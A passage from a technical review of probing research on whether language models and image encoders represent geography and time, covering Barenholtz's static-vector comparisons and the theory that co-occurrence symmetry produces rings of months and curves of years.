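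Larger models have wider vectors, which could by itself raise a probe's scores. To rule this out, Godey and colleagues doubled the width by joining each vector to a copy of itself, and the scores got slightly worse. This is a fairly weak control because a copy adds no new directions for a linear probe to use, whereas a wider model has thousands of extra directions that could happen to correlate with latitude. Reducing all the models' vectors to the same number of main directions would be a better check.

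Training data also matters. The multilingual models XLM-R and mGPT did worse than comparable models, even though their training text presumably covered more of the world. In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments, Llama-2 did far better than Pythia at similar sizes. They suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

In the Pythia family, the probes were least accurate for places in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and more accurate for countries whose names appeared more often in a sample of the training text. A place's population did not have this effect. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but the errors shrank proportionally more where they were already small, so they became more unequal in relative terms.

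All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. For newer families the evidence is patchier and rarely uses the same test:

- *Llama 3.2.* *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) decoded the coordinates of points of interest with a linear probe, though nonlinear probes were more accurate. Linear probes did badly at predicting the distance between two places from their combined vectors, with an R² of 0.20. This says little about the map, because distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates and a linear probe would struggle even with perfect ones.
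- *GPT-OSS, Qwen and Gemma.* *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted nonlinear probes to models tuned on descriptions of locations within cities. Giving the models explicit location information during tuning lowered the errors in all three families. These results are about what tuning can add.
- *Qwen and Mistral.* *GPSBench* (2026) scores answers to questions about places and coordinates. Accuracy in the Qwen family rose from 40.2% at 8 billion parameters to 62.5% at 235 billion, which fits the trend in the probes but reveals nothing about the internal arrangement.

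For historical dates, the comparison across model families is limited to Llama-2 and Pythia. A timeline can be decoded from both, and it gets better as the models get larger.

### Do the maps match each other?

If probes recover the real map from two models, the probes' outputs must agree with each other, whatever the shapes of the vectors behind them. Suppose the latitudes predicted from the two models correlate with the true latitudes at $r_1$ and $r_2$. Their correlation with each other then has a floor:

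$$r_{12} \;\ge\; r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If each probe explains 90% of the variance, the floor is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, simply because both probes have the same target.

Comparing the probes' mistakes would be more informative. If two models both put the same Bolivian towns too far north, the target can't explain the shared error. Ridge regression does pull all predictions towards the average, which makes both probes err in the same direction for remote places, so that effect would have to be subtracted first. A more direct test would compare two models' raw vectors for a few thousand cities, using RSA or a Procrustes distance, with shuffles restricted to cities in the same country. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Godey and colleagues report either comparison.

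A few studies come closer, though none compares positions on a map. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B thousands of social situations set in 75 countries. They averaged each model's vectors for a country and computed the distances between countries, as RSA requires. For 43 of the countries, they compared these distances with those in the World Values Survey, a survey of people's beliefs. The correlations were 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. Correlations this weak barely constrain how well the models agree with each other. By the formula above, the correlation between Llama's and Qwen's distances could be as low as −0.63.

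Arif and colleagues measured how far each model's vector moved when the prompt named a country, compared with a prompt that named none. In all three models, the United States produced the smallest shift, and other English-speaking countries produced smaller shifts than most. So three model families from different companies share a default position, probably because much of their training text is in English. This similarity is in how they arrange cultures, and it might not extend to where they place cities.

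The most direct evidence of a shared shape comes from models trained on different languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) paired separately trained monolingual models, matching English with French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese. It fits a single rotation between two models on translated sentence pairs. Without refitting, it applies that rotation to the first model's vector for a word in the middle of a fill-in-the-blank prompt, such as a country whose capital the model has to supply, and inserts the result into the second model. This recovered most of the effect of inserting a vector from the second model itself, while uninformed control vectors did no better than chance.

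A rotation can't stretch anything, so success here requires much more similarity than finding a good probe in each model does. It is also some evidence that the models use these representations in the same way, since the second model computes its answer from the first model's vector. But the test only requires the vector for "France" to land somewhere that represents France in the second model, so it would work equally well if the models differed in which countries they place close together.

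### Maps in image encoders

A photograph often contains clues to where it was taken, such as road signs, buildings and vegetation. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues applied the ridge-probe method to photographs from Flickr and a landmark collection in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They used at most five photographs per region from each source to keep Europe and North America from dominating.

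Encoders trained on images alone mostly averaged an R² below 0.3, though larger ones did better. Larger models also trained on text averaged above 0.4, and reached 0.8 on landmarks and street scenes. In the cleanest comparison, MetaCLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions, beat an image-only encoder that was trained on the same collection and had more than ten times as many parameters. Captions often name the place in the picture, so part of the map in such a model may have come from language.

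Astruc, Dufour and colleagues (2024), in *OpenStreetView-5M*, found a less consistent advantage for text. They trained a small neural network to predict coordinates from frozen encoders, using 4.9 million street-level photographs, and tested it on pictures at least a kilometre from any of those. Three of the encoders had the same architecture and size:

| Encoder | Training | Mean error (km) | Correct country |
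|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | images only | 2,233 | 46.9% |
| CLIP | images and captions, public LAION-2B collection | 2,358 | 44.8% |
| CLIP | images and captions, OpenAI's own collection | 1,688 | 53.3% |

DINOv2 beat one version of CLIP and lost to the other, so the choice of training data can matter more than whether it includes captions. The difference from the 2026 results may also reflect the readout, because a nonlinear network trained on millions of examples can extract information that a linear probe trained on a few thousand would miss.

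Fine geographic detail is harder to read from a frozen encoder, much as it was for New York places in Llama-2. In *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026), readouts from frozen CLIP barely improved on CLIP's guesses without further training about regions of Greater Los Angeles, at 39% accuracy. Retraining the encoder raised accuracy to between 76% and 82%.

Whether a model is given a place's name or a photograph of it also affects what a probe can find. With place names, asking Llama-2 for coordinates hardly changed the probe's results. With photographs, Locatelli and colleagues found that a similar request greatly improved the readout from Qwen2.5, up to an R² of 0.88 on landmarks. Without the request, the signal in Gemma 3 weakened so much in the later layers that R² sometimes fell below zero.

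None of these scores shows that an image encoder arranges places as a map does. Dry hills in California and Spain look alike, so an encoder could put them close together and still keep enough other detail for a probe to separate them. Comparing an image encoder's arrangement with a language model's requires vectors for the same places from both. *Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping* (2025) represents survey locations by both satellite images and language-model embeddings. After alignment with CCA, matched pairs had a median cosine similarity of about 0.60, which the paper calls suggestive evidence of partial alignment. However, even unrelated embeddings would score above zero after such an alignment. A real match could also come from shared information about wealth or climate, even if the two models arranged the locations quite differently.

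## How much of the map is already in fixed word vectors?

Liétard and colleagues (2021) found that word2vec's static vectors did about as well as the transformers of the time. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison for the better-known results on Llama-2, using the place names and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released.

### The same probes on simpler vectors

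Barenholtz also kept their split into training and test names and their ridge probe. The static vectors came from GloVe (trained on 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire), word2vec (about 100 billion tokens of Google News) and fastText. Many names have several words, and for these Barenholtz averaged the word vectors, so "Caspian Sea" lies halfway between "Caspian" and "sea". These are the R² values on the test names that each collection covers, beside the published values for Llama-2-7B:

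| Vectors | Coordinates | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| word2vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Averaging words is a crude way to represent a name. The vector for "Washington" mixes a president, a state and a city. Wikipedia2Vec gets around this by learning a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so the state has its own. Such *entity vectors* exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. Barenholtz compared them with Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B on the test items that have one:

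| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

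On year of death, the entity vectors do better than Pythia and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2. On place coordinates, they match Pythia's R², but their median error is twice Pythia's. The two measures can differ because R² squares the errors, so it depends heavily on the largest ones, while the median reflects the error for a typical place. Llama-2 is clearly better on coordinates by both measures, with a median error less than a third of the entity vectors'.

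The comparison favours the entity vectors. A transformer has to work out from the name alone which Washington is meant, while the entity vector already belongs to the right one. Wikipedia2Vec was also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets, and in its standard form it uses the links between articles as well as their text. Barenholtz accepts most of this and presents the entity vectors as an existence proof that, once somebody has identified the place, fixed associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's score.

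The items with entity vectors are also easier than the rest. On places without an entity vector, Llama-2's R² falls to about 0.70 and GloVe's to about 0.3. On the full dataset, the models would probably rank in the same order, since all of them do worse on the items without entity vectors, but their scores would be lower than those in the second table.

The transformers' advantage seems to come from their layers. Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's input embeddings over all the tokens of a name and got an R² of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as for static vectors. Just combining a name's tokens therefore doesn't explain the advantage.

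### How a probe can score well by sorting

A high R² doesn't necessarily mean that a probe has put places in the right order. The total spread of latitudes, for example, splits exactly into a part between countries and a part within them:

$$\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2 = \sum_g n_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2 + \sum_g\sum_{i\in g}(y_i-\bar y_g)^2$$

Here $\bar y_g$ is the mean latitude of country $g$ and $n_g$ is its number of places. If nearly all the spread is in the first term, a predictor that uses only each place's country will have an R² close to 1.

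Suppose two invented countries have three towns each, and three predictors estimate the towns' latitudes. The first gives every town its country's mean latitude. The second reverses the north-south order of the towns within each country. The third puts the towns within each country in the right order but doesn't distinguish between the two countries.

| Town | True latitude | Country mean | Countries upside down | Local order only |
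|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| A2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| A3 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 34 |
| B1 | 46 | 50 | 54 | 26 |
| B2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| B3 | 54 | 50 | 46 | 34 |
| **R²** | | **0.97** | **0.90** | **0.03** |

The upside-down map scores about as well as Llama-2 does on real places, while perfect local order is worth almost nothing.

In the real data too, country or century alone accounts for nearly all the variation. Barenholtz built an *oracle*, a predictor that is given part of the answer. It assigns each test place the average coordinates of the training places in its true country, and its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any model's. An oracle given only the century of a figure's death has an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

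To measure ordering within groups, Barenholtz subtracted each group's mean from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. Within countries, the correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2, 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia, and 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no representation in this comparison scored above 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage is mostly better sorting into countries and centuries. Word associations carry this kind of information because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people from one century share events and vocabulary.

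This conclusion is better supported for places than for dates. A century is a narrow slice of a timeline nearly 2,800 years long, so a model could have a real timeline and still fail to order people within a century if the timeline were blurry. Suppose that a share $w$ of the variance lies within groups, that the probe's predictions are calibrated, and that its errors have nothing to do with group boundaries. The correlation within groups should then be

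$$r_{\text{within}} = \sqrt{\frac{wR^2}{wR^2 + 1 - R^2}}$$

Barenholtz's figures give $w$ = 0.004 for centuries and about 0.04 for latitude within countries. This is how an evenly blurred timeline or map would compare with the correlations Barenholtz measured:

| | Within centuries: expected | Measured | Within countries, latitude: expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
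| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

For dates, the measured values almost exactly match what a blurred timeline would produce, so they are not evidence against one. For places, all three representations have less local order than an evenly blurred map would, which suggests that the probe is partly sorting by country. Llama-2 is closest to the blurred map and GloVe is furthest from it.

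Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This discards all local order, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Local order therefore contributes little to R², but averaging would also cancel random errors in the predictions of an imprecise map.

### Leaving out a continent

Sorting works only for groups that appear in the probes' training data, so Gurnee and Tegmark left single countries out of it. But a missing country's neighbours are still in the data, and they may share its language or history.

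Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time and pooled the predictions for all five. Every representation had an R² below zero. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89, and the entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. (Zero is a demanding standard here, because it corresponds to guessing the average of all places, including those missing from the probe's training data.)

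Some of these failures are weak evidence about the models. A probe trained without the Americas has almost no examples from the western half of the world, so it has to extrapolate far beyond its training data. The median longitude error for the Americas was over 140 degrees for all four of the word vectors and transformers that Barenholtz tested. The result for Europe is harder to explain this way. Europe's longitudes lie between those of America and Asia, and many North American and Asian places are at similar latitudes, so a probe reading a common latitude direction should have predicted European latitudes reasonably well. But Llama-2's median error for those latitudes was 34 degrees, not much better than GloVe's 38.

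Barenholtz did the same with dates, dividing the years of death into five blocks with equal numbers of people. Pooled R² was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia, −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the entity vectors. Most of the error was at the ends of the timeline. For people who died before 1151, Llama-2's median error was 509 years, but for those who died between 1600 and 1814 it was 97 years, compared with 183 for GloVe. With random splits, the median over all periods was 101 years for Llama-2 and 174 for GloVe. Llama-2 can therefore fill a gap in the middle of the timeline fairly well, as Gurnee and Tegmark's results for missing centuries also suggest. The entity vectors had matched Llama-2 on the random split, so equal R² on familiar periods doesn't guarantee equally good generalisation to new ones.

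### Subtracting what static vectors predict

Two sets of vectors can give similar maps for different reasons. To see how much of the transformers' map overlaps with the static one, Barenholtz fitted a linear map $\hat B$ from the static vectors $S$ to a transformer's activations $A$ on the training items, and then split the activations in two:

$$A = S\hat B + (A - S\hat B)$$

Barenholtz split the activations into the part that static vectors predict and the remainder. The predictable part made up a third or less of the variance. Removing it lowered Llama-2's R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, and from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33 for year of death, depending on which static vectors Barenholtz used. One control test removed the same amount of variance along random directions, and another repeated the subtraction with static vectors assigned to the wrong names. Performance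 hardly changed in either test, so the loss depends on what the static vectors contain about each item.

But both kinds of vector contain information about countries, and that alone could explain the overlap. Barenholtz therefore also subtracted from the activations everything that yes-or-no country labels could predict. R² fell to 0.01 or less, but this would also happen with a perfect map. If we subtract each country's average position in the two-country example, A1 and B1 both end up at −4, and a probe can no longer tell which country is further north.

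A new probe on Llama-2's leftover activations ordered places within countries much better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23. The original probe probably missed some local information because it was fitted to the whole world, where separating the countries mattered most. When Barenholtz also removed everything else the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 when he removed random directions instead. So the static vectors can't linearly predict most of Llama-2's local order, and the transformer has a real advantage here. Adding the static vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so they give a linear probe almost no information about position that it can't already get from Llama-2.

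### Which words carry the signal

Many words are more common near the names of some places than others, though no single word gives a place's coordinates. Barenholtz compared the GloVe vectors of 15,923 frequent words with the averaged vectors of 33,500 place names. The words most similar to eastern places included British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those most similar to western places included American universities such as "purdue". The words most similar to southern places included "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue". The correlations with latitude or longitude reached 0.45. Among thousands of words, some will always correlate by chance, and Barenholtz treats the lists of extremes as descriptive only.

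A more direct test was to remove from the place vectors the directions spanned by one category of words, then refit the probe. Removing the directions for country names lowered the R² for latitude by 0.095, from 0.47, compared with an average of 0.032 for matched sets of random words. Removing those for climate or region words also lowered it, but by less. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 86 cities, removing country names lowered R² by 0.41. The much smaller drop with 33,500 places suggests that the signal is spread across many words.

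### Independent evidence about static vectors

Barenholtz's current version dates from 6 October 2026, so there has been little time for published replies, but older, separate work supports its main finding. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) predicted hundreds of facts about 260 countries from word2vec vectors. They measured error as how far a prediction misplaced a country in the ranking of all countries, as a fraction of the list. Latitude and longitude were the most predictable numerical facts, with an average error of 0.07, compared with 0.30 for guessing the mean. International calling codes were also predictable (0.12 against 0.27) because they follow geography. Numeric ISO codes, which are in roughly alphabetical order, were not (0.26 against 0.23). So a probe on static vectors can't recover arbitrary numbers attached to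 a country.

Static word vectors can also partly reproduce the map's shape. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trained word vectors on Wikipedia and, without using a probe, found the main directions along which the vectors for the 48 contiguous US states varied. The states' values along these directions changed gradually across the map, and language models showed a similar pattern. Country labels can't have produced this layout, because all the places are in one country.

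These results could mean that Llama-2's map is less remarkable than it seemed, or that word2vec has a crude map of its own. On the second reading, the map recurs across a broader range of models, including some with no layers. Agreement between two language models also becomes less surprising, since each may agree with GloVe nearly as well. In the earlier version of the paper, Barenholtz noticed that GloVe and word2vec made similar mistakes, such as moving Buenos Aires towards the centre of the map, and attributed them to a shared source in text. Ridge regression pulls predictions towards the average, which could also explain the Buenos Aires error, so that error is weak evidence for a common distortion.

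Barenholtz tested no transformer larger than Llama-2-7B. Current models may have much better local order, but their answers still tend to be coarse. In *GPSBench*, Gemini-2.5-Pro matched coordinates to the right country 96.5% of the time and to the right city 23.0% of the time. The figures for GPT-5.1 were 81.1% and 12.9%. However, there are far more cities than countries to choose from, so a slightly imprecise map with no country boundaries would produce a similar gap.

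Barenholtz recommends running every probing experiment on static vectors as well, and reporting both how large the model's advantage is and whether it goes beyond finer sorting. Barenholtz's paper does this for reported "pain" and emotion directions in language models too, and finds that averaged word vectors reproduce part of those results. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) shows why the comparison is needed. It defines a time axis by subtracting the embeddings of late texts from those of early ones, and ranks other texts by their cosine similarity to the axis. With modern embedding models, this recovers meaningful chronological order in data such as State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. But presidents talk about different things in different decades, and the models listed in the paper include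 no static vectors to show how well vocabulary alone could order the speeches.

A stronger test would use text whose words suggest the wrong answer, such as a passage about London, Ontario, that never names Canada. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran a similar test outside geography, probing Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a user's request would require. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that saw only the text, one of which used sentence embeddings.

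## Why do months form a circle and years a curve in so many models?

Months and weekdays are easier to study than place names because there are few of them and nobody disputes their order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange them in a ring. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each of a model's vectors as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped directions that pointed in similar ways, rebuilt the vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most.

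In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century each had their items in order around a ring. All three ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups on an automatic score for shapes that don't split into independent one-dimensional features. Mistral 7B also had rings for weekdays and months.

To find out whether models use the rings, Engels and colleagues had them complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is".

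| Model | Weekday questions right, of 49 | Month questions right, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 weekday and 12 month questions right, so GPT-2 has the rings but can't do the arithmetic.

For Llama and Mistral, the researchers fitted a probe that mapped the vector at the day's name to a position on a circle. They then moved the vector to another day's position and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as inserting the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. The two coordinates in this plane are therefore enough to identify the day. The experiment doesn't show that later layers need the days to be in calendar order, since seven points in any arrangement on a plane could also identify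 the day.

### Seven points or a continuous ring

If the ring worked like a clock face, a point between Monday and Tuesday would represent a time such as late Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where adding the words "very late" to a day moved its vector slightly towards the next day.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the ring is seven separate states. They moved the weekday vector around the ring at constant speed in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. Mentioning a clock time moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the vector along the ring barely changed the model's prediction of a train's departure hour. Moving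 it off the ring, in the direction that separates early from late times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. In tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the weekday vectors also fell into seven clusters with little between them.

The clock times are the best evidence because they show that the model represents the time of day, but elsewhere. The calendar order of the seven clusters still needs an explanation.

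### How models space the years

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-2's representations of years followed a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but that recent years were further apart. Distances along the curve fitted much better when the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. The correlation between the distances was then 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers tried the logarithm after even spacing had failed, so the fit doesn't confirm a prediction made in advance, and a slightly different reference year might fit nearly as well.

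Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, found a similar compression in the answers of larger models. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. Of three candidate predictors, distance on a logarithmic scale running outwards from 2025 best matched most models' ratings. When the prompt called the same digits "numbers" instead of years, an ordinary logarithmic scale worked best for most models.

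The researchers fixed 2025 as the reference year instead of fitting it. They separately checked where in the range each model treated neighbouring years as least alike. This was around 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. The models that show the pattern clearly therefore agree more on its form than on its centre.

The models also differ in how the pattern develops across layers. In the Qwen models, linear probes detected the plain logarithmic distance in early layers and the distance from 2025 in later ones, after the plain distance had faded. In the larger Llama models, both were still present in the final layers. Li and colleagues suggest that the pattern originates in the training text, since years in the distant past and future also lie close together in three text-embedding models (networks that turn a whole text into one vector).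 But those networks are trained too, so this is only indirect evidence about the text.

### Why regular text makes a circle

Karkada and colleagues derive the shapes directly from word counts. Their starting point is that word2vec and similar methods approximately factorise a table with one entry for each pair of words,

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

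where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other and $P_i$ is the overall frequency of word $i$. The approximation on the right is the pointwise mutual information from Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence. An eigenvector of $M$ is a pattern over the words that multiplying by $M$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each coordinate of the learned word vectors is one of the leading eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

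Suppose now that $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart two months are in the calendar. January and February then have the same entry as November and December, and also as December and January. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*. It makes each row of the months' table a copy of the row above, shifted by one place, which mathematicians call a circulant matrix. If $C(d)$ is the entry for months $d$ steps apart, then

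$$\sum_{j} C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12} = \lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12}$$

for every whole number $k$. This holds because the months $d$ steps before and after month $i$ have the same weight, and $\cos(a+b)+\cos(a-b) = 2\cos a\cos b$. A wave that completes $k$ cycles a year is therefore an eigenvector. The corresponding sine wave is one too, with the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs.

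As an example, let the entry halve with each month of separation: $C$ = 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 for months 0 to 6 steps apart. For one cycle a year,

$$\lambda_1 = 1 + 2\left(\tfrac12(0.866) + \tfrac14(0.5) + \tfrac18(0) - \tfrac1{16}(0.5) - \tfrac1{32}(0.866)\right) - \tfrac1{64} = 1.98$$

The other eigenvalues follow in the same way:

| Cycles per year, $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
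|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The pattern for $k=0$ is the same for every month, so it disappears when we subtract the average vector. The largest remaining eigenvalue belongs to the slowest cosine and sine. They place month $m$ at

$$0.575\,\big(\cos 30m^\circ,\ \sin 30m^\circ\big)$$

which is a circle with the months in calendar order.

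The full shape is less round than this picture. In the example, the circle accounts for 44% of the variance, and the pair that goes round twice a year accounts for another 22%. Adding one direction from that second pair makes the ring rise and fall twice, like the rim of a saddle. Modell and colleagues saw similar bends when they plotted Mistral's months and weekdays in three dimensions. With all the waves included, opposite months are only 1.4 times as far apart as neighbours, compared with 3.9 times on a flat circle. Two models could therefore show the same ring in a two-dimensional plot even if the full distances between their months differ considerably.

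### Years, maps and linear probes

Years don't wrap around, so the slowest wave no longer has to return to its starting point. Take five evenly spaced years and let $M_{ij}$ again halve with each step. The two leading directions, after subtracting the average, place them as follows:

| Year | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.62 | 0.43 |
| 2 | −0.48 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.56 |
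| 4 | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

As the years advance, their position along the first direction rises steadily, while their position along the second falls and rises again, so the years form a horseshoe. Further directions add faster waves, which appear as ripples in the curve.

For places on a map, each matrix entry depends on distance in two dimensions. The slowest waves run across the map and from top to bottom, and the next slowest bend the result into a curved sheet. Real places aren't evenly spaced, so for the 48 contiguous US states Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically, using an exponential function of the distance between the states' centres. The leading eigenvectors still varied slowly across the country.

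A linear probe can use the faster waves to straighten the curve. Its target is a straight ramp, such as the year itself, which a sum of sines can approximate. For a coordinate $x$ between −1 and 1 on a loop,

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac12\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac13\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

One sine gives an R² of 0.61, two give 0.76, three give 0.83 and ten give 0.94. Karkada and colleagues prove that the unexplained share shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of directions used. The guarantee is weaker for a two-dimensional map, where halving the error may take four times as many directions.

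A ramp is hard to fit to a loop, such as the months, because it has to drop back to its start. On an open range, such as years, the first direction may already be close to a ramp. If it were exactly half a wave, it alone would fit the ramp with an R² of 0.99, however much the other directions bent the timeline.

### Tests on real text and real models

The derivation depends on the symmetry holding in text. Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. Pairs of months and pairs of years both followed the symmetry approximately, and their association fell roughly exponentially with the distance between them. The researchers estimated the rate of this fall from the counts and could then predict the relative sizes of all the waves. Word vectors trained on the same text formed the predicted ring for months and open curve for the years 1700 to 2020. The theory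 predicted the overall size of the shapes less well, because the real table has many negative eigenvalues and the simple version of the theory assumes it has none.

The exceptions have plausible explanations. The researchers left out "May" when they computed the plane of the ring because the word is also a verb. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, perhaps because Wikipedia has an unusually large number of articles about them.

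Google's language model Gemma 2 2B had the same ring of months and curve of years. It splits years into single digits, so its representations of years with the same ending, such as 1735 and 1835, were more similar than the theory predicts. The gradual patterns across US states found in word vectors also appeared in Gemma 2 and in the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma. The researchers set aside Gemma 2's largest pattern because it separated one-token state names from two-token names. The two neural models in these tests are closely related, so the rings in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral are better evidence that the shapes recur across model families.

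Logarithmic spacing of years doesn't fit strict translation symmetry, under which 1900 and 1910 would be as far apart as 1980 and 1990. The derivation could still apply if the symmetry held on a logarithmic scale. But the theory assumes that scale, so it would not explain why models compress the distant past.

### The ring without the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the ring depends on sentences that mention two months together. The paper's abstract describes removing all such sentences, but the researchers actually edited the table of counts. They gave every pair of months the value that two unrelated words would have, which sets the months' block of $M$ to zero, and left all other entries unchanged.

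If the vectors had as many dimensions as there are words, they would reproduce those zeros and the ring would disappear. But with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the ring survived and the months stayed in the right order. The inner products between the months' vectors came close to the deleted values.

Their explanation is that many other words depend on the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August". Suppose each seasonal word $i$ has a peak time $t_i$, and its frequency at time of year $t$ is

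$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and falls away on both sides. If words occur independently of one another once the time of year is given, averaging over the year yields

$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

where $K$ is the average over the year of $g$ multiplied by a shifted copy of itself. The association between two words then depends only on the gap between their peaks. The symmetry is no longer an assumption about months but a consequence of a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects the whole vocabulary.

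The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so erasing a few entries has little effect. With 1,200 such words, a hundred for each month, and associations that halve with each month of separation as before, the eigenvalue for one cycle a year is about 187 and the next one down is about 87. Setting the 144 month entries to zero can shift any eigenvalue by at most 3, so the slowest waves still have the largest eigenvalues and keep almost the same shape. Real seasonal words are more weakly associated than this, but the month entries are also a tiny part of the real table.

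To test the explanation, the researchers built vectors from a much smaller table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs erased. The months still formed a ring, but they didn't when the researchers replaced the seasonal words with number words from "one" to "seventeen".

Two models can both arrange the months in a ring even if they were trained on different sentences about months, because almost any large sample of text contains enough seasonal vocabulary to produce the ring.

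### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. In mathematics, a group is a set of moves that you can combine and undo. For months, the moves are shifts around the calendar. Storan and colleagues prove that if every move in a group leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, the coordinates of the word vectors come from the group's *irreducible representations*, the smallest building blocks for writing its moves as matrices. For shifts around the calendar, these are sines and cosines. On 17 million words of Wikipedia, the predicted positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the labels.

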